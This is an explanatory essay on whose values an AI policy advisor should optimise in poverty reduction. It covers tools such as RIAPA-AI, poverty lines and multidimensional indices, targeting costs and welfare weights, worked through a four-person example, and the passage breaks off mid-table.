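# Whose values an AI policy advisor should optimise when the goal is global poverty reduction

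## What an AI policy advisor does and where values enter

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that compares or proposes public policies for the people who decide on them. In poverty reduction, it might help a finance ministry divide a budget among cash transfers, rural roads and school meals, or help an aid agency choose between countries. To rank options, the system needs an objective, which is the quantity or rule that puts one option ahead of another. It also works for a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it gives advice. Economists, philosophers, governments and people who live in poverty disagree about what the objective should be and who should set it. Ministry economists faced this disagreement long before AI, but AI adds scale, since developers can offer one system, with one set of built-in assumptions, to dozens of countries.

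A ministry that could once pay for two programmes without comparing them may now have to pick one, because aid is shrinking. Official aid from the major donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to USD 174.3 billion, the largest yearly fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Their direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%, as did their funding for ordinary development programmes, which had grown by 24.2% between 2019 and 2024. The OECD projects a further fall in official aid of 5.8% in 2026. The 2025 figures are preliminary, and final ones are due in December 2026.

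### One request, step by step

Suppose the finance ministry of a low-income country asks an advisor how to spend next year's anti-poverty budget. The work has five steps: define the problem, choose an objective, predict what each option would do, rank the options, and word the advice.

Much of defining the problem is fact-finding, such as establishing how large the budget is, how many people live in each district, and what they eat, earn and own. But someone also has to decide what counts as poverty (too little money, or also bad health and no schooling) and whose poverty to include. For example, they have to decide whether to count refugees, or children who will be poor in twenty years if nobody builds a school now.

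Someone also has to draw up the list of options. If the ministry names three programmes, the advisor ranks those three, and the top-ranked one may be worse than a land reform or a tax change that nobody put on the list. Whether an option is affordable or legal is a factual matter. Calling an option "politically impossible" combines a forecast about who would block it with a decision to let them.

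Choosing the objective is the most obvious value judgement of the five steps. "Reduce poverty" is not specific enough, because a count of people below a poverty line and a measure of how far below it they fall can favour different programmes. It also leaves open how much a gain to a destitute household counts against the same gain to a household just under the line. Facts cannot show that an objective is the right one, though they can show that it is impossible to measure with the available data.

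Expertise in economics matters most for prediction. Whether a cash transfer will push up local food prices and whether families will use a new road are questions with true answers, even when nobody knows them yet. Values still enter through the choice of which effects to predict. An advisor that forecasts consumption but ignores who controls the money inside the household has, in effect, given that control a weight of zero. Values also enter through the choice of how much evidence an effect needs before it counts, which determines whether the advisor prefers a well-tested programme with modest gains or a speculative one with large gains.

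Once the objective and the predictions are fixed, ranking the options is mostly arithmetic. It involves less judgement than any other step, although it looks like it involves the most. Even when people disagree about how to weight the measures, the advisor can drop a programme if another option matches or beats it on every one. That conclusion still depends on which measures people chose to consider.

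The advisor then has to put the result into words. The numbers and their margins of error are factual, but the advisor chooses whether to begin with the households that gain or those that lose, and whether to give one recommendation or several. "Fund school meals" and "fund school meals if you care most about children's health" can rest on the same calculations, but only the second lets the minister see that there was a value judgement to make. How far an advisor may go beyond such conditional advice is a separate dispute.

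### What exists in 2026

RIAPA-AI, an existing assistant from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in Washington, closely resembles this imagined advisor. According to IFPRI's *KIPPRA and CGIAR Policy Innovations Enhance Policy Modelling Skills* (2026), James Thurlow of IFPRI launched it this year at the annual regional conference of KIPPRA, a Kenyan policy research institute, and a follow-up meeting led to a proposal for yearly training of researchers across Eastern Africa. The system joins a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a computable general equilibrium model, a set of thousands of equations representing a whole economy. After a shock, a solver works through the equations until prices and quantities reach a new balance.

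Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Assistant for Country-Level Economic Modeling*, describe three stages:

- The language model turns a question in plain words into changes to the economic model's inputs. The user can clear up ambiguities over several exchanges and has to confirm the scenario.
- A solver computes the new state of the economy. The language model has no influence on this part.
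- The language model writes a report of 10 to 12 pages, under instructions to use only the computed numbers.

All this takes about two minutes and costs less than a dollar in computing. The Kenyan pilot covers 46 sectors and ten household groups (five spending levels, each split into rural and urban), and the goal is to cover 40 countries.

Of the five steps, RIAPA-AI does the predicting and part of the wording. It reports relative winners, losers and trade-offs. None of its three stages weighs a gain to the rural poor against a loss to the urban poor, so whoever reads the report still chooses the objective.

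Mukashov and colleagues drew up 80 scenarios to test RIAPA-AI and had three senior economists grade the answers. RIAPA-AI's reports got full marks every time. Eight IFPRI modellers got full marks for correctness in 93.3% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model working without the equations, did so in 60.5%. On tracing who wins and who loses, Gemini's figure fell to 38.2%. However, the system's own builders ran the test, the paper has had no formal external review, and the human modellers each worked through ten scenarios at unusual speed. The graders also judged whether the economics was sound, not whether the forecasts later came true in Kenya. The comparison therefore supports using a formal model over a chatbot alone, but gives little evidence of how often the formal model is right.

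One scenario shows why the factual part still matters. The testers cut cereal productivity by 20%, as a severe drought might. Gemini predicted that rural households would suffer most. In the economic model, the urban poor were hit hardest, because food prices rose and rural households sell more crops than they buy. If the model is right, a minister with good values who relied on Gemini's forecast would have sent relief to rural households when the urban poor needed it more.

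Values still enter a formal model, because the user chooses what it holds fixed. If tax rates are fixed, a new transfer is paid for out of government savings, but if savings are fixed, direct taxes have to change instead, and different people bear the cost. The choice is partly a forecast of what the ministry will do and partly a decision about who should pay. The inputs also limit which policies the model can assess. They include world prices, productivity, taxes, subsidies and tariffs, so legal aid for evicted tenants can be modelled only if someone can express it as a change in one of these inputs.

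The outputs have similar limits. According to CGIAR's *Rural Investment and Policy Analysis*, the model behind RIAPA-AI has indicators for poverty, diet quality and women's inclusion. In the crop-failure tests, Gemini predicted that parents would take children out of school because they could not pay the fees. The graders reasonably marked this down as invention, since no computed result supported it. But a rule that admits only computed effects would also leave out a real effect on schooling unless the model had a variable for it.

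Most of the AI that governments in poorer countries buy does something narrower. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, used a language model to sort about six million procurement contracts. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, back-office purchases of AI were mainly for decision support, satellite mapping and early warning, and mainly of systems that forecast or classify. The sample from these countries is small (1,640 contracts, compared with 11,156 from high-income countries) and excludes any AI used without a contract.

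The World Bank's main example comes from Kenya's courts, where an algorithm assigns more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. Court officers make every final decision. The algorithm's designers wanted both a fairer spread of cases and more successful mediations, but those aims can conflict. Sending every hard case to the best mediators might settle more disputes while overloading a few people, so someone had to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

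Targeting cash transfers is closer to anti-poverty policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo needed to get money to people quickly and without physical contact, but it had no complete register of who was poor. Researchers working with the government combined mobile phone records with satellite images to estimate each subscriber's poverty, and the Novissi programme paid those estimated to be poorest through their phones. The decision to reach the poorest came first, and the algorithm was then used to find them.

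Togo's phone-based programme aimed at the poorest 29% in rural areas and missed 53% of them, according to the 2022 evaluation by Emily Aiken and colleagues, which Nowak (2026) summarises in *AllotNet*. The government's alternatives, which picked whole areas, would have missed 55 to 67%. A proxy means test, which estimates living standards from visible things such as household assets, would have missed about 37%, but it required a register that Togo lacked. The phone method was therefore a modest improvement on what the government could have done at the time.

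Phone data performed worse in later work in Bangladesh. Aiken and colleagues compared the methods in a programme for the poorest 21% of the population, and the World Bank reports that phone data correctly identified only 32% of those eligible. The proxy means test identified 52%, and a lottery would have identified 21%. Phone data are much cheaper to collect, which leaves more money for transfers, but only 45% of households thought the phone-based method was fair.

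These error rates measure how accurately a method identifies the intended recipients. They don't show whether the cash should have gone to the poorest or, say, to the people whose incomes had fallen furthest in the pandemic. The Bangladesh data also couldn't settle whether perceived unfairness is bad in itself or just a nuisance for the people running the programme.

None of these systems designs anti-poverty policy for many countries on its own authority, and neither the World Bank nor IFPRI describes one that does. The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* predicts that AI will enter public services task by task, from inside existing institutions. That seems more likely in the near future, and it makes the question of values harder to notice because no minister hands over the choice of objective all at once. The choice can be made unnoticed in a default setting,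 a list of indicators or the first line of a report.

### Which values, and whose

People often treat two questions about an advisor as one. The question of content is which values the objective should express. The question of the principal is whose values they are and who gets to change them. People can agree on one question and disagree on the other. A donor and a ministry may both want to minimise the number of people below the poverty line but disagree about which of them has the right to decide. Two villages may agree that residents should decide, and then choose different objectives.

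In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly distinguishes three sources of failure: a badly specified objective, a lack of information about what the system is doing, and a conflict among the people it affects. Fixing one does not fix the others, so an advisor with a precise objective and fully transparent workings could still serve one group at another's expense.

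In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) ask which people those should be. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how it affects others. It has social alignment when it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, the economic term for uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

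In one example, Mark runs a social network and builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement. He finds that it also increases political polarisation, but he keeps using it. The system does what Mark wants, so it fails only at social alignment. If Mark were dismayed by the polarisation, the same system with the same effects would also fail at direct alignment, because the goal he gave it was too narrow to capture what he wanted.

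If the operator is a finance ministry instead of Mark, and the minister wants relief to go to districts that voted for the government, an advisor that finds the cheapest way to do this is directly aligned but badly misaligned with the country. The value of loyalty to the operator therefore depends largely on the operator's intentions. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) concludes that AI may help governments with sound institutions collect taxes and oversee spending, but may entrench the elite in states run for the elite's benefit.

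Aligning the advisor with society instead requires a society with settled preferences. Korinek and Balwit concede that no general method combines many people's rankings into one complete and consistent ranking, short of letting one person dictate. They fall back on a partial ordering. For example, citizens may agree that option A is better than both B and C, but disagree about B and C. A socially aligned advisor must then never put B or C above A, and it has no instruction for ranking B against C. Korinek and Balwit also expect agreement to shrink as the group grows. This is a problem for an advisor that serves many countries, because fewer of its rankings can claim general agreement.

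An operator's good intentions do not ensure that the advisor serves society's goals. Korinek and Balwit point out that an altruist who misreads what society wants, and has the power to act on that mistake, has become a dictator. The same could happen to a developer who builds a sincerely held theory of welfare into a tool for forty finance ministries.

There are five main answers to what the advisor should optimise. Two specify content, two name a principal, and one proposes a procedure:

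- The advisor should maximise an impartial measure of welfare, which takes in everyone's well-being regardless of who they are or where they live.
- It should uphold universal standards of rights and capabilities (what people are really able to do and be), so that gains to some cannot buy off the deprivation of others.
- It should follow the people who live in poverty, who know what poverty is like and will live with the results.
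- It should serve governments and their citizens, who have the authority to set their own country's priorities.
- It should combine these rival values through a procedure that all sides have reason to accept as fair, since none of them has won the argument outright.

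## How poverty is measured and how the measure changes the advice

Whichever of these five answers an advisor follows, it needs a way to tell who is poor and how poor they are. The most familiar measure is the headcount, the share of people who live below a poverty line. Somebody has to choose that line, which is a daily amount of consumption or income.

### Where the $3.00 line comes from

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day. This is in international dollars at 2021 prices, each of which buys roughly as much in any country as one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the Bank chose this line by taking the median of the poverty lines that low-income countries set for themselves.

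National lines come in local currencies and often vary by region and household size, so the Bank converts each into a single comparable amount. For example, Ethiopia's official poverty rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less that year, so the Bank took $2.59 as Ethiopia's line. The Bank had usable lines for 23 low-income countries, ranging from about $1.50 to $5. The median was $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

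The international poverty line is very low. In the World Bank data story *Past, Present, and Future*, Mahler (2026) calls it an austere definition of poverty and notes that richer countries set higher lines. Germany's is about $39 a day in the same units. At a line of about $30, close to Britain's, 80% of the world would be poor.

The Bank adopted the $3.00 line in June 2025, replacing one of $2.15 at 2017 prices, and its count of extremely poor people rose by 125 million. Yet the same update showed the world's poorest people consuming more than the Bank had previously estimated. Our World in Data separates two changes that worked in opposite directions:

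- New household surveys, above all from India, and new price data raised the estimated incomes of poor people. The income that marks off the poorest tenth of the world went from $2.34 to $3.00 a day, a rise of 16% after inflation. If the Bank had only adjusted its old line for inflation, to $2.38, its count for 2024 would have dropped by about 150 million, to roughly 540 million.
- The line itself went up by 40%, far more than the 11% needed to keep pace with inflation. This raised the count from 540 million to 817 million.

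The line rose so much mainly because several low-income countries had raised their own lines, most of them to match better surveys that recorded more of what people were already consuming. A family might report $2.40 a day on a short questionnaire and $3.00 on a longer one without having any more to eat. With the line at $2.38, better surveys alone could have moved families out of poverty on paper. So it would be a mistake to treat 540 million as the true count and the other 277 million as an invention.

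The revision was only partly a correction, because the median also depends on which countries the Bank classes as low-income and where their governments choose to draw the line. The India Forum (2025) puts the jump at 200 million people and argues that the Bank's basic approach was bound to produce one, noting that the 2005 update added 400 million. Households on $2.60 a day, which the Bank did not count as extremely poor in May 2025, were included in June. If an advisor's objective is to minimise the number of people below the international line, a few governments' decisions about their own statistics can change its advice to everyone else.

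About 811 million people, or one in ten, live in poverty, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, but the share has not changed since 2019. The 2026 figure is a "nowcast", which means the Bank carried older survey results forward using economic growth rates and assumed that everyone in a country gains or loses at the same rate. If growth has gone mostly to the rich, the nowcast will show a fall in poverty that did not happen, and the error will not be found until the next survey.

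A new survey can change the poverty count considerably. When the World Bank added a survey from Pakistan to its data, the count for the country's region rose by 21 million. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page gives 826 million people in poverty for 2026 at the same $3.00 line, 15 million more than the Bank's latest figure.

### Four people and four options

A small example shows how the choice of measure changes the advice. A country has four people: A lives on $1.00 a day, B on $2.00, C on $2.80 and D on $5.00. The ministry has $1.20 a day to spend and asks the advisor to choose among four options:

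- Option 1 gives $1.00 to B and $0.20 to C, which brings both of them exactly to the $3.00 line.
- Option 2 gives all $1.20 to A, who then lives on $2.20.
- Option 3 pays for clean water and child nutrition for the households of A and B. Nobody's consumption changes.
- Option 4 is a fuel subsidy. D gains $0.90, C gains $0.10, and the scheme loses $0.20 along the way.

At the start, three of the four people are below the line, so the headcount is 0.75. Only Option 1 changes it, reducing it to 0.25. An advisor that minimises the headcount would therefore choose Option 1, and A, the poorest person in the country, would get nothing, because the cheapest way to reduce a headcount is to pay the people closest to the line.

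Economists have a family of formulas that can also take account of how far below the line people are, named after James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke:

P(α) = (1/N) × Σ [(z − yᵢ) / z]^α

Here N is the number of people in the country, z is the poverty line and yᵢ is the consumption of person i. The sum runs only over people below the line. The user picks the exponent α. When α is 0, each poor person adds 1 to the sum and the formula gives the headcount. When α is 1, each poor person adds their shortfall as a share of the line, and the formula gives the poverty gap. When α is 2, it gives the squared gap, in which large shortfalls count for much more than small ones.

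At the start, A is $2.00 short of the $3.00 line, B is $1.00 short, C is $0.20 short and D has no shortfall. Dividing each shortfall by $3.00 gives 0.667, 0.333, 0.067 and 0. These add up to 1.067, and dividing by four people gives a poverty gap of 0.267.

| | Headcount (α = 0) | Poverty gap (α = 1) | Squared gap (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0.267 | 0.140 |
| Option 1: B and C to the line | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
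| Option 2: everything to A | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Option 3: water and nutrition | 0.75 | 0.267 | 0.140 |
| Option 4: fuel subsidy | 0.75 | 0.258 | 0.139 |

Options 1 and 2 tie on the poverty gap because both give the full $1.20 to people below the line without lifting anyone above it, and under this measure a dollar counts the same whichever poor person receives it. The squared gap favours Option 2. Under that measure, an extra cent counts in proportion to the recipient's shortfall, so a cent for A ($2.00 short) counts ten times as much as a cent for C ($0.20 short). This ratio is a welfare weight, which is how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another, and surveys cannot show whether it should be one or ten.

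Options 1 and 2 each match or beat Option 4, the fuel subsidy, on all three measures. Option 4 also loses on total consumption, because it adds only $1.00. A case for it would need a special reason to favour D, or an effect that the example leaves out, such as avoiding a riot over fuel prices.

Moving the poverty line can change how the options rank, even when the formula stays the same. With a line of $2.38, C is no longer poor. Option 1 then leaves A $1.38 short, while Option 2 leaves A and B short by a combined $0.56, so Option 2 alone does best on the poverty gap. With a line of $4.20, which the World Bank uses for lower-middle-income countries, C would need $1.40 to cross it. The budget is too small to lift anyone over that line, so the headcount stays at 0.75 under every option. A ministry that asked for the largest fall in the headcount at $4.20 would get no recommendation, even though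 its budget could still make A much better off.

### The cost of not knowing who is poor

The advisor in the example knows exactly what each person consumes, but real programmes don't, because household surveys typically reach between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of this missing information. They used surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's extremely poor people, to estimate the cost of bringing each country's poverty rate down to 1% with cash transfers. The rate across these countries was 12% at the last survey, using the older $2.15 line.

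A realistic programme would cost an estimated $170 billion a year. If everyone's consumption were known, the same reduction in the total shortfall would cost $31 billion. The realistic programme costs 5.5 times as much because it has to rely on proxies such as family size, housing and livestock, and households that match on these proxies can live on very different amounts.

The four-person country shows how the extra cost arises. The shortfalls of A, B and C add up to $3.20 a day, so a programme with exact data on everyone's income could end poverty for that amount. If all four people look alike in the records, the programme has to pay each of them $2.00 a day to make sure that A reaches the line. That costs $8.00 a day, or 2.5 times the total shortfall. D gets $2.00 without being poor, and B and C together get $2.80 more than they need.

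Sahoo and colleagues' method does much better than paying everyone the same amount. It uses between 40 and 411 characteristics per household, depending on the country, to estimate the whole spread of consumption among similar households, not just the average. It then sets payments to close as much of the poverty gap as the budget allows. Giving every person the full value of the poverty line would cost about five times as much. But each further cut in the poverty rate costs more than the last, because the remaining poor people are the hardest to tell apart from everyone else. In Malawi, where 70% of people are extremely poor, paying everyone the same amount costs little more than the best targeted scheme.

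Raising the poverty line to $3.00 increases the cost for the 23 countries from $170 billion to $268 billion. The lower figure is already close to the total official aid that major donor governments gave in 2025.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared policies that minimise the poverty gap with policies that minimise the headcount. They call a policy weakly equitable if a larger budget never reduces anyone's payment, and if worse-off groups get at least as much of any extra money as better-off ones. They prove that minimising the poverty gap always gives a weakly equitable policy, but minimising the headcount does not always do so. When the groups consist of households that look alike in the data, the gap-minimising policy also achieves the lowest possible poverty rate in the worst-off group.

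Although this fairness worsens the headcount in the example, where Option 2 leaves it at 0.75, it did not do so in the data from the 23 countries. There, policies designed to close the gap reduced the headcount at least as cheaply as policies designed to reduce the headcount. To minimise the headcount, a programme has to estimate how many people in each group are just below the line, which is harder to learn from a survey than what minimising the gap requires.

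So for cash transfers, a minister who only cares about the headline poverty rate currently has little reason to ask an advisor to minimise it directly. This may change, because the result comes largely from how hard it is to estimate consumption. With perfect information, Options 1 and 2 conflict as sharply as ever. If AI systems become much better at predicting what each household consumes, paying the people just below the line will become a more effective way to lower the headline rate.

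The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking of methods. The study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. It assumes that all the money is new and that the transfers do not change prices or wages, although payments averaging 11% of a country's GDP probably would. Most of the surveys are several years old, and they tend to miss refugees and displaced people.

### Counting deprivations instead of dollars

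Option 3 improves none of the three consumption measures. A and B still live on $1.00 and $2.00 a day, because the example doesn't count clean water from a public tap or a feeding programme as consumption. A measure of multidimensional poverty, which counts overlapping deprivations in health, education and living standards, gives a different result.

The best-known one is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative. It uses a method that Sabina Alkire developed with James Foster, one of the economists behind the consumption formulas. UNDP's *2025 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI)* (2025) sets out the ten indicators:

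| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any child or any adult under 70 is undernourished (where data exist) | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | a child under 18 died in the five years before the survey | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | nobody old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 |
| School attendance | a child of school age, up to class eight, is not attending | 1/6 |
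| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | its toilet is not of an improved type, or it shares it with other households | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | its floor, roof or walls are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
| Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one item from a list such as radio, bicycle or refrigerator | 1/18 |

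The calculation has three steps:

1. For each household, add up the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived. The result is a score between 0 and 1.
2. Count everyone in the household as poor if the score is one third or more.
3. Multiply the share of people who are poor by the average score among the poor. Dehingia (2025), in *Global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, calls these two numbers incidence and intensity.

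Suppose the households of A and B each have an undernourished child, no clean water, a wood fire for cooking, no proper toilet and a dirt floor. Nutrition adds 3/18 and the other four add 1/18 each, so both score 7/18, just over the cut-off of 6/18. C and D have no deprivations. If we count only these four people, incidence is 0.5, intensity is 7/18 and the index is 0.194.

Option 3 removes the deprivations in nutrition and water, which together have a weight of 4/18. The deprivation scores of A and B fall to 3/18, below the cut-off, and the index drops to zero. An advisor that minimised the index would choose Option 3 and report that multidimensional poverty had ended, even though one person would still live on $1.00 a day and two would still cook with wood and have dirt floors.

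This comparison assumes that cash has no effect on the ten indicators, which favours Option 3. Option 2 more than doubles what A can spend. If A's household spent enough of the money on food to end the child's undernourishment, its score would fall to 4/18 and A too would leave multidimensional poverty. An advisor that compares cash with services therefore has to forecast how families will spend the cash.

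Like the poverty line, the cut-off also favours helping households near it. Suppose the ministry could provide a toilet and a safe floor to one household. If a household that scores 7/18 gets them, its score falls to 5/18 and it drops out of the index, so the index loses all 7/18. If a household that scores 14/18 gets them, it stays poor at 12/18 and the index loses only 2/18. The same toilet and floor count 3.5 times as much when they go to the less deprived household. A pure headcount would be worse still, since it would not count the second household's improvement at all.

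UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion people in acute multidimensional poverty, or 18.9% of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers. More than half are children. The total rose by 51.5 million from the previous update, the first increase since the index began in 2010. As with the $3.00 line, not all of the rise comes from more families becoming worse off. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of it to revised population figures in 95 countries that had no new survey, and the rest to changes in poverty rates, population shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered.

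### Who set the weights

UNDP gives each of the three dimensions a third of the total weight, and splits each third equally among its indicators. These weights determine how much very different misfortunes count relative to each other, even though equal weighting looks neutral. The death of a child adds 3/18 to a household's score, the same as having no electricity, a wood fire and a dirt floor combined. Under these weights, a household that has lost a child but has no other deprivation is not counted as poor.

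Few parents would probably accept that exchange. The weights are also the same in all 108 countries, although going without electricity may matter more in one place than another. When poverty is measured by consumption, the weights come partly from prices, which reflect what people are willing to give up for one thing rather than another. A fixed index has no equivalent. Someone who takes this objection seriously might publish the ten deprivation rates separately and leave the trade-offs to people who are accountable for them.

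However, a ministry that can't afford everything will trade water against schooling whether or not anyone writes down a weight. Consumption measures contain weights too, and some are hard to defend. In the example, clean water from a free public tap is valued at zero. Prices also reflect the choices of people with money to spend, so they are a poor guide to what a destitute family needs. The weights in an index are at least published, so a critic can change them and redo the calculation.

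Separate rates for each problem also hide whether the same households have several at once. In each of two villages, half the households could lack clean water and half could have an undernourished child. In one village the same households might have both problems, while in the other every household has exactly one. The rates would be identical, and only a count of each household's problems would show that the first village has a group of people who are much worse off.

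These replies show that a ministry needs some weights, but they don't show that UNDP's are the right ones. An advisor can test whether its advice depends on the weights by changing them. If all ten indicators counted equally, A and B would start at 5/10 and Option 3 would take them to 3/10, so they would still move from above the one-third cut-off to below it. This suggests that the choice of Option 3 doesn't depend heavily on the weights. A choice between clean water and school places for different villages might, and in that case the advisor should show the ministry which weights lead to which answer.

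In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) cites work by Sabina Alkire and colleagues showing that designing a poverty measure involves value judgements. He also cites the economist Martin Ravallion on the need to state the motives behind a measure and its limits. Mussgnug argues that developers who train AI systems to predict poverty from satellite images or phone records often skip this step. They train the system to predict one published measure and call the output "poverty". A ministry that uses the resulting map may never learn that a different measure would have marked different districts as poor.

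### One country with four poverty rates

India shows how much the choice can matter. The Tribune's *India's extreme poverty declines from 27.1% to 2.6% in 12 years* reports these figures from a World Bank brief of October 2026:

| Measure | Year | Share of Indians who are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3.00 a day | 2023 | 2.6% |
| Below $4.20 a day | 2023 | 16.1% |
| World Bank multidimensional measure | 2022–23 | 15.5% |
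| Oxford multidimensional index | 2019–21 | 16.4% |

The Oxford figure comes from a survey taken two to four years before the others, partly during the pandemic, so both timing and method may explain why it differs from the World Bank's multidimensional figure. The two consumption rates and the Bank's multidimensional rate describe nearly the same period. If all three are accurate, only 2.6% of Indians lived on less than $3.00 a day, so at least 12.9% lived on that amount or more but were poor on the multidimensional measure.

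The last three rates are close together, but similar totals don't show that a $4.20 line and a multidimensional measure count the same people as poor. A family with $5.00 a day per person, no schooling and an undernourished child could be poor on the multidimensional measure only, and a family with $4.00, a clean kitchen and children in school could be poor on the consumption measure only. To find out how many families are in each group, a researcher needs both kinds of data on the same households. Without them, a ministry that targets cash by consumption cannot tell how many undernourished children it will miss.

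Extreme poverty in India fell from 27.1% in 2011 to 2.6% in 2023, but the World Bank warned that better survey methods may account for part of the recent gains. An aid agency whose advisor used the $3.00 line would see few poor people left in India and might send its money elsewhere. If the advisor used either multidimensional measure, the agency would see about one Indian in six still lacking things such as schooling, adequate food or a toilet.

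## The case for maximising an impartial measure of welfare

To choose between spending its next million dollars on toilets in India, cash in Malawi or malaria medicine in Nigeria, an aid agency needs a common scale for different gains to different people. Knowing how many Indians lack a toilet is not enough. The first of the five answers supplies a scale by adding up everyone's welfare and counting a gain the same wherever the person lives. The agency then chooses whatever does the most good per dollar.

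Supporters of this view argue that nobody chooses their birthplace, so a border is no reason to give a child's illness less weight. They also argue that a ministry can spend each dollar only once, so picking a programme that does half as much good as another leaves people sick or hungry whom the same money could have helped.

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where donors should send money, works roughly this way. It directed $427 million to programmes between February 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. GiveWell admits in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that translating suffering and death into units of value can seem callous. It argues that someone has to decide where the money goes because there isn't enough to prevent every avoidable death.

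### One score for the whole society

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's situation into one score for the whole society. A common one for consumption is the isoelastic function:

W = Σ yᵢ^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or W = Σ ln yᵢ when ε = 1

As before, yᵢ is the consumption of person i, but the sum now includes everybody, not just people below a poverty line. The inequality parameter ε sets how quickly an extra cent loses value as a person gets richer. A cent for someone who lives on y counts in proportion to 1/y^ε. When ε is 0, a cent counts the same for everyone. When ε is 1, a cent for A, who lives on $1.00 a day, counts five times as much as a cent for D, who lives on $5.00, and when ε is 2, it counts 25 times as much.

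With ε at 1 the score is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Going from $1 to $2 counts as much as going from $15 to $30. If everyone's welfare counts equally, a dollar for someone on $1 a day adds about 30 times as much to the score as a dollar for someone at Britain's poverty line, so an advisor with this objective would send most British donors' money abroad.

The table gives the rise in the score under each of the four options:

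| | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: B and C to the line | 1.20 | 0.474 | 0.190 |
| Option 2: everything to A | 1.20 | 0.788 | 0.545 |
| Option 2 if A consumes only half | 0.60 | 0.470 | 0.375 |
| Option 3: water and nutrition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 4: fuel subsidy | 1.00 | 0.201 | 0.043 |

Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column. With ε at 1, Option 2 easily beats Option 1, because A's consumption more than doubles, while B's rises by half and C's by 7%.

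But if A owes money to a lender who takes half of whatever she receives, she goes from $1.00 to only $1.60. With ε at 1, the gain falls to 0.470 and Option 1 moves narrowly ahead. With ε at 2, Option 2 still wins by almost two to one. A ministry should choose Option 2 if the share of the money that becomes consumption for A is at least 51% with ε at 1, or at least 20% with ε at 2.

Utilitarians and prioritarians have different reasons for setting ε above zero. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, thinks that extra money does less for the rich. Ten dollars buys D a nicer dinner and buys A several days of food. *Designing social protection programs using theory and experimentation* uses this reasoning to justify transfers to the poor, provided the taxes that fund them do little economic damage. A prioritarian thinks that gains to the worse off matter more in themselves,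 even when they add the same amount of well-being.

A utilitarian and a prioritarian can agree on every fact and still use different formulas. Suppose both believe that a person's well-being, u, equals ln y. The utilitarian adds up the u's, which gives ε = 1. The prioritarian first applies a function to each u that flattens as well-being rises, such as −e^(−u). Since u is ln y, this equals −1/y, the isoelastic function with ε = 2. Evidence about how much good money does people can therefore inform the utilitarian's choice of ε, but the prioritarian's also depends on a moral choice that surveys cannot correct.

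Utilitarians and prioritarians also disagree about people who benefit less from money. Suppose A has a chronic illness, so an extra dollar improves her life half as much as it would a healthy person's who is just as poor. A utilitarian would give the dollar to the healthy person, while a prioritarian might give it to A because she is worse off to begin with.

### The poorest households or the ones that gain most

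Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied a real version of the choice between Options 1 and 2. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, they asked whether a cash programme in western Kenya should go to the most deprived households or to the ones it would help most. An earlier version (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash without conditions, paid about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. That was three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. Researchers surveyed households in both paid and unpaid villages between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to begin.

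Haushofer and colleagues analysed 4,749 households. They used machine learning and 16 facts of the kind governments already collect, such as household size and livestock, to predict how much each household would consume without the cash and how much the cash would add to its consumption. They then compared the half of the sample that looked poorest with the half that looked likely to gain most.

Only 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half expected to gain most from the cash. Without the cash, people in the poorest half each consumed roughly $500 a year (in international dollars), and people in the half expected to gain most consumed roughly $900. The cash raised a household's yearly consumption by $247 in the poorest half and by $405 in the half expected to gain most.

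Now suppose a planner can pay only half of the households. With the isoelastic function, the choice depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Share of the poorest half who get paid | Share of the biggest gainers who get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% |

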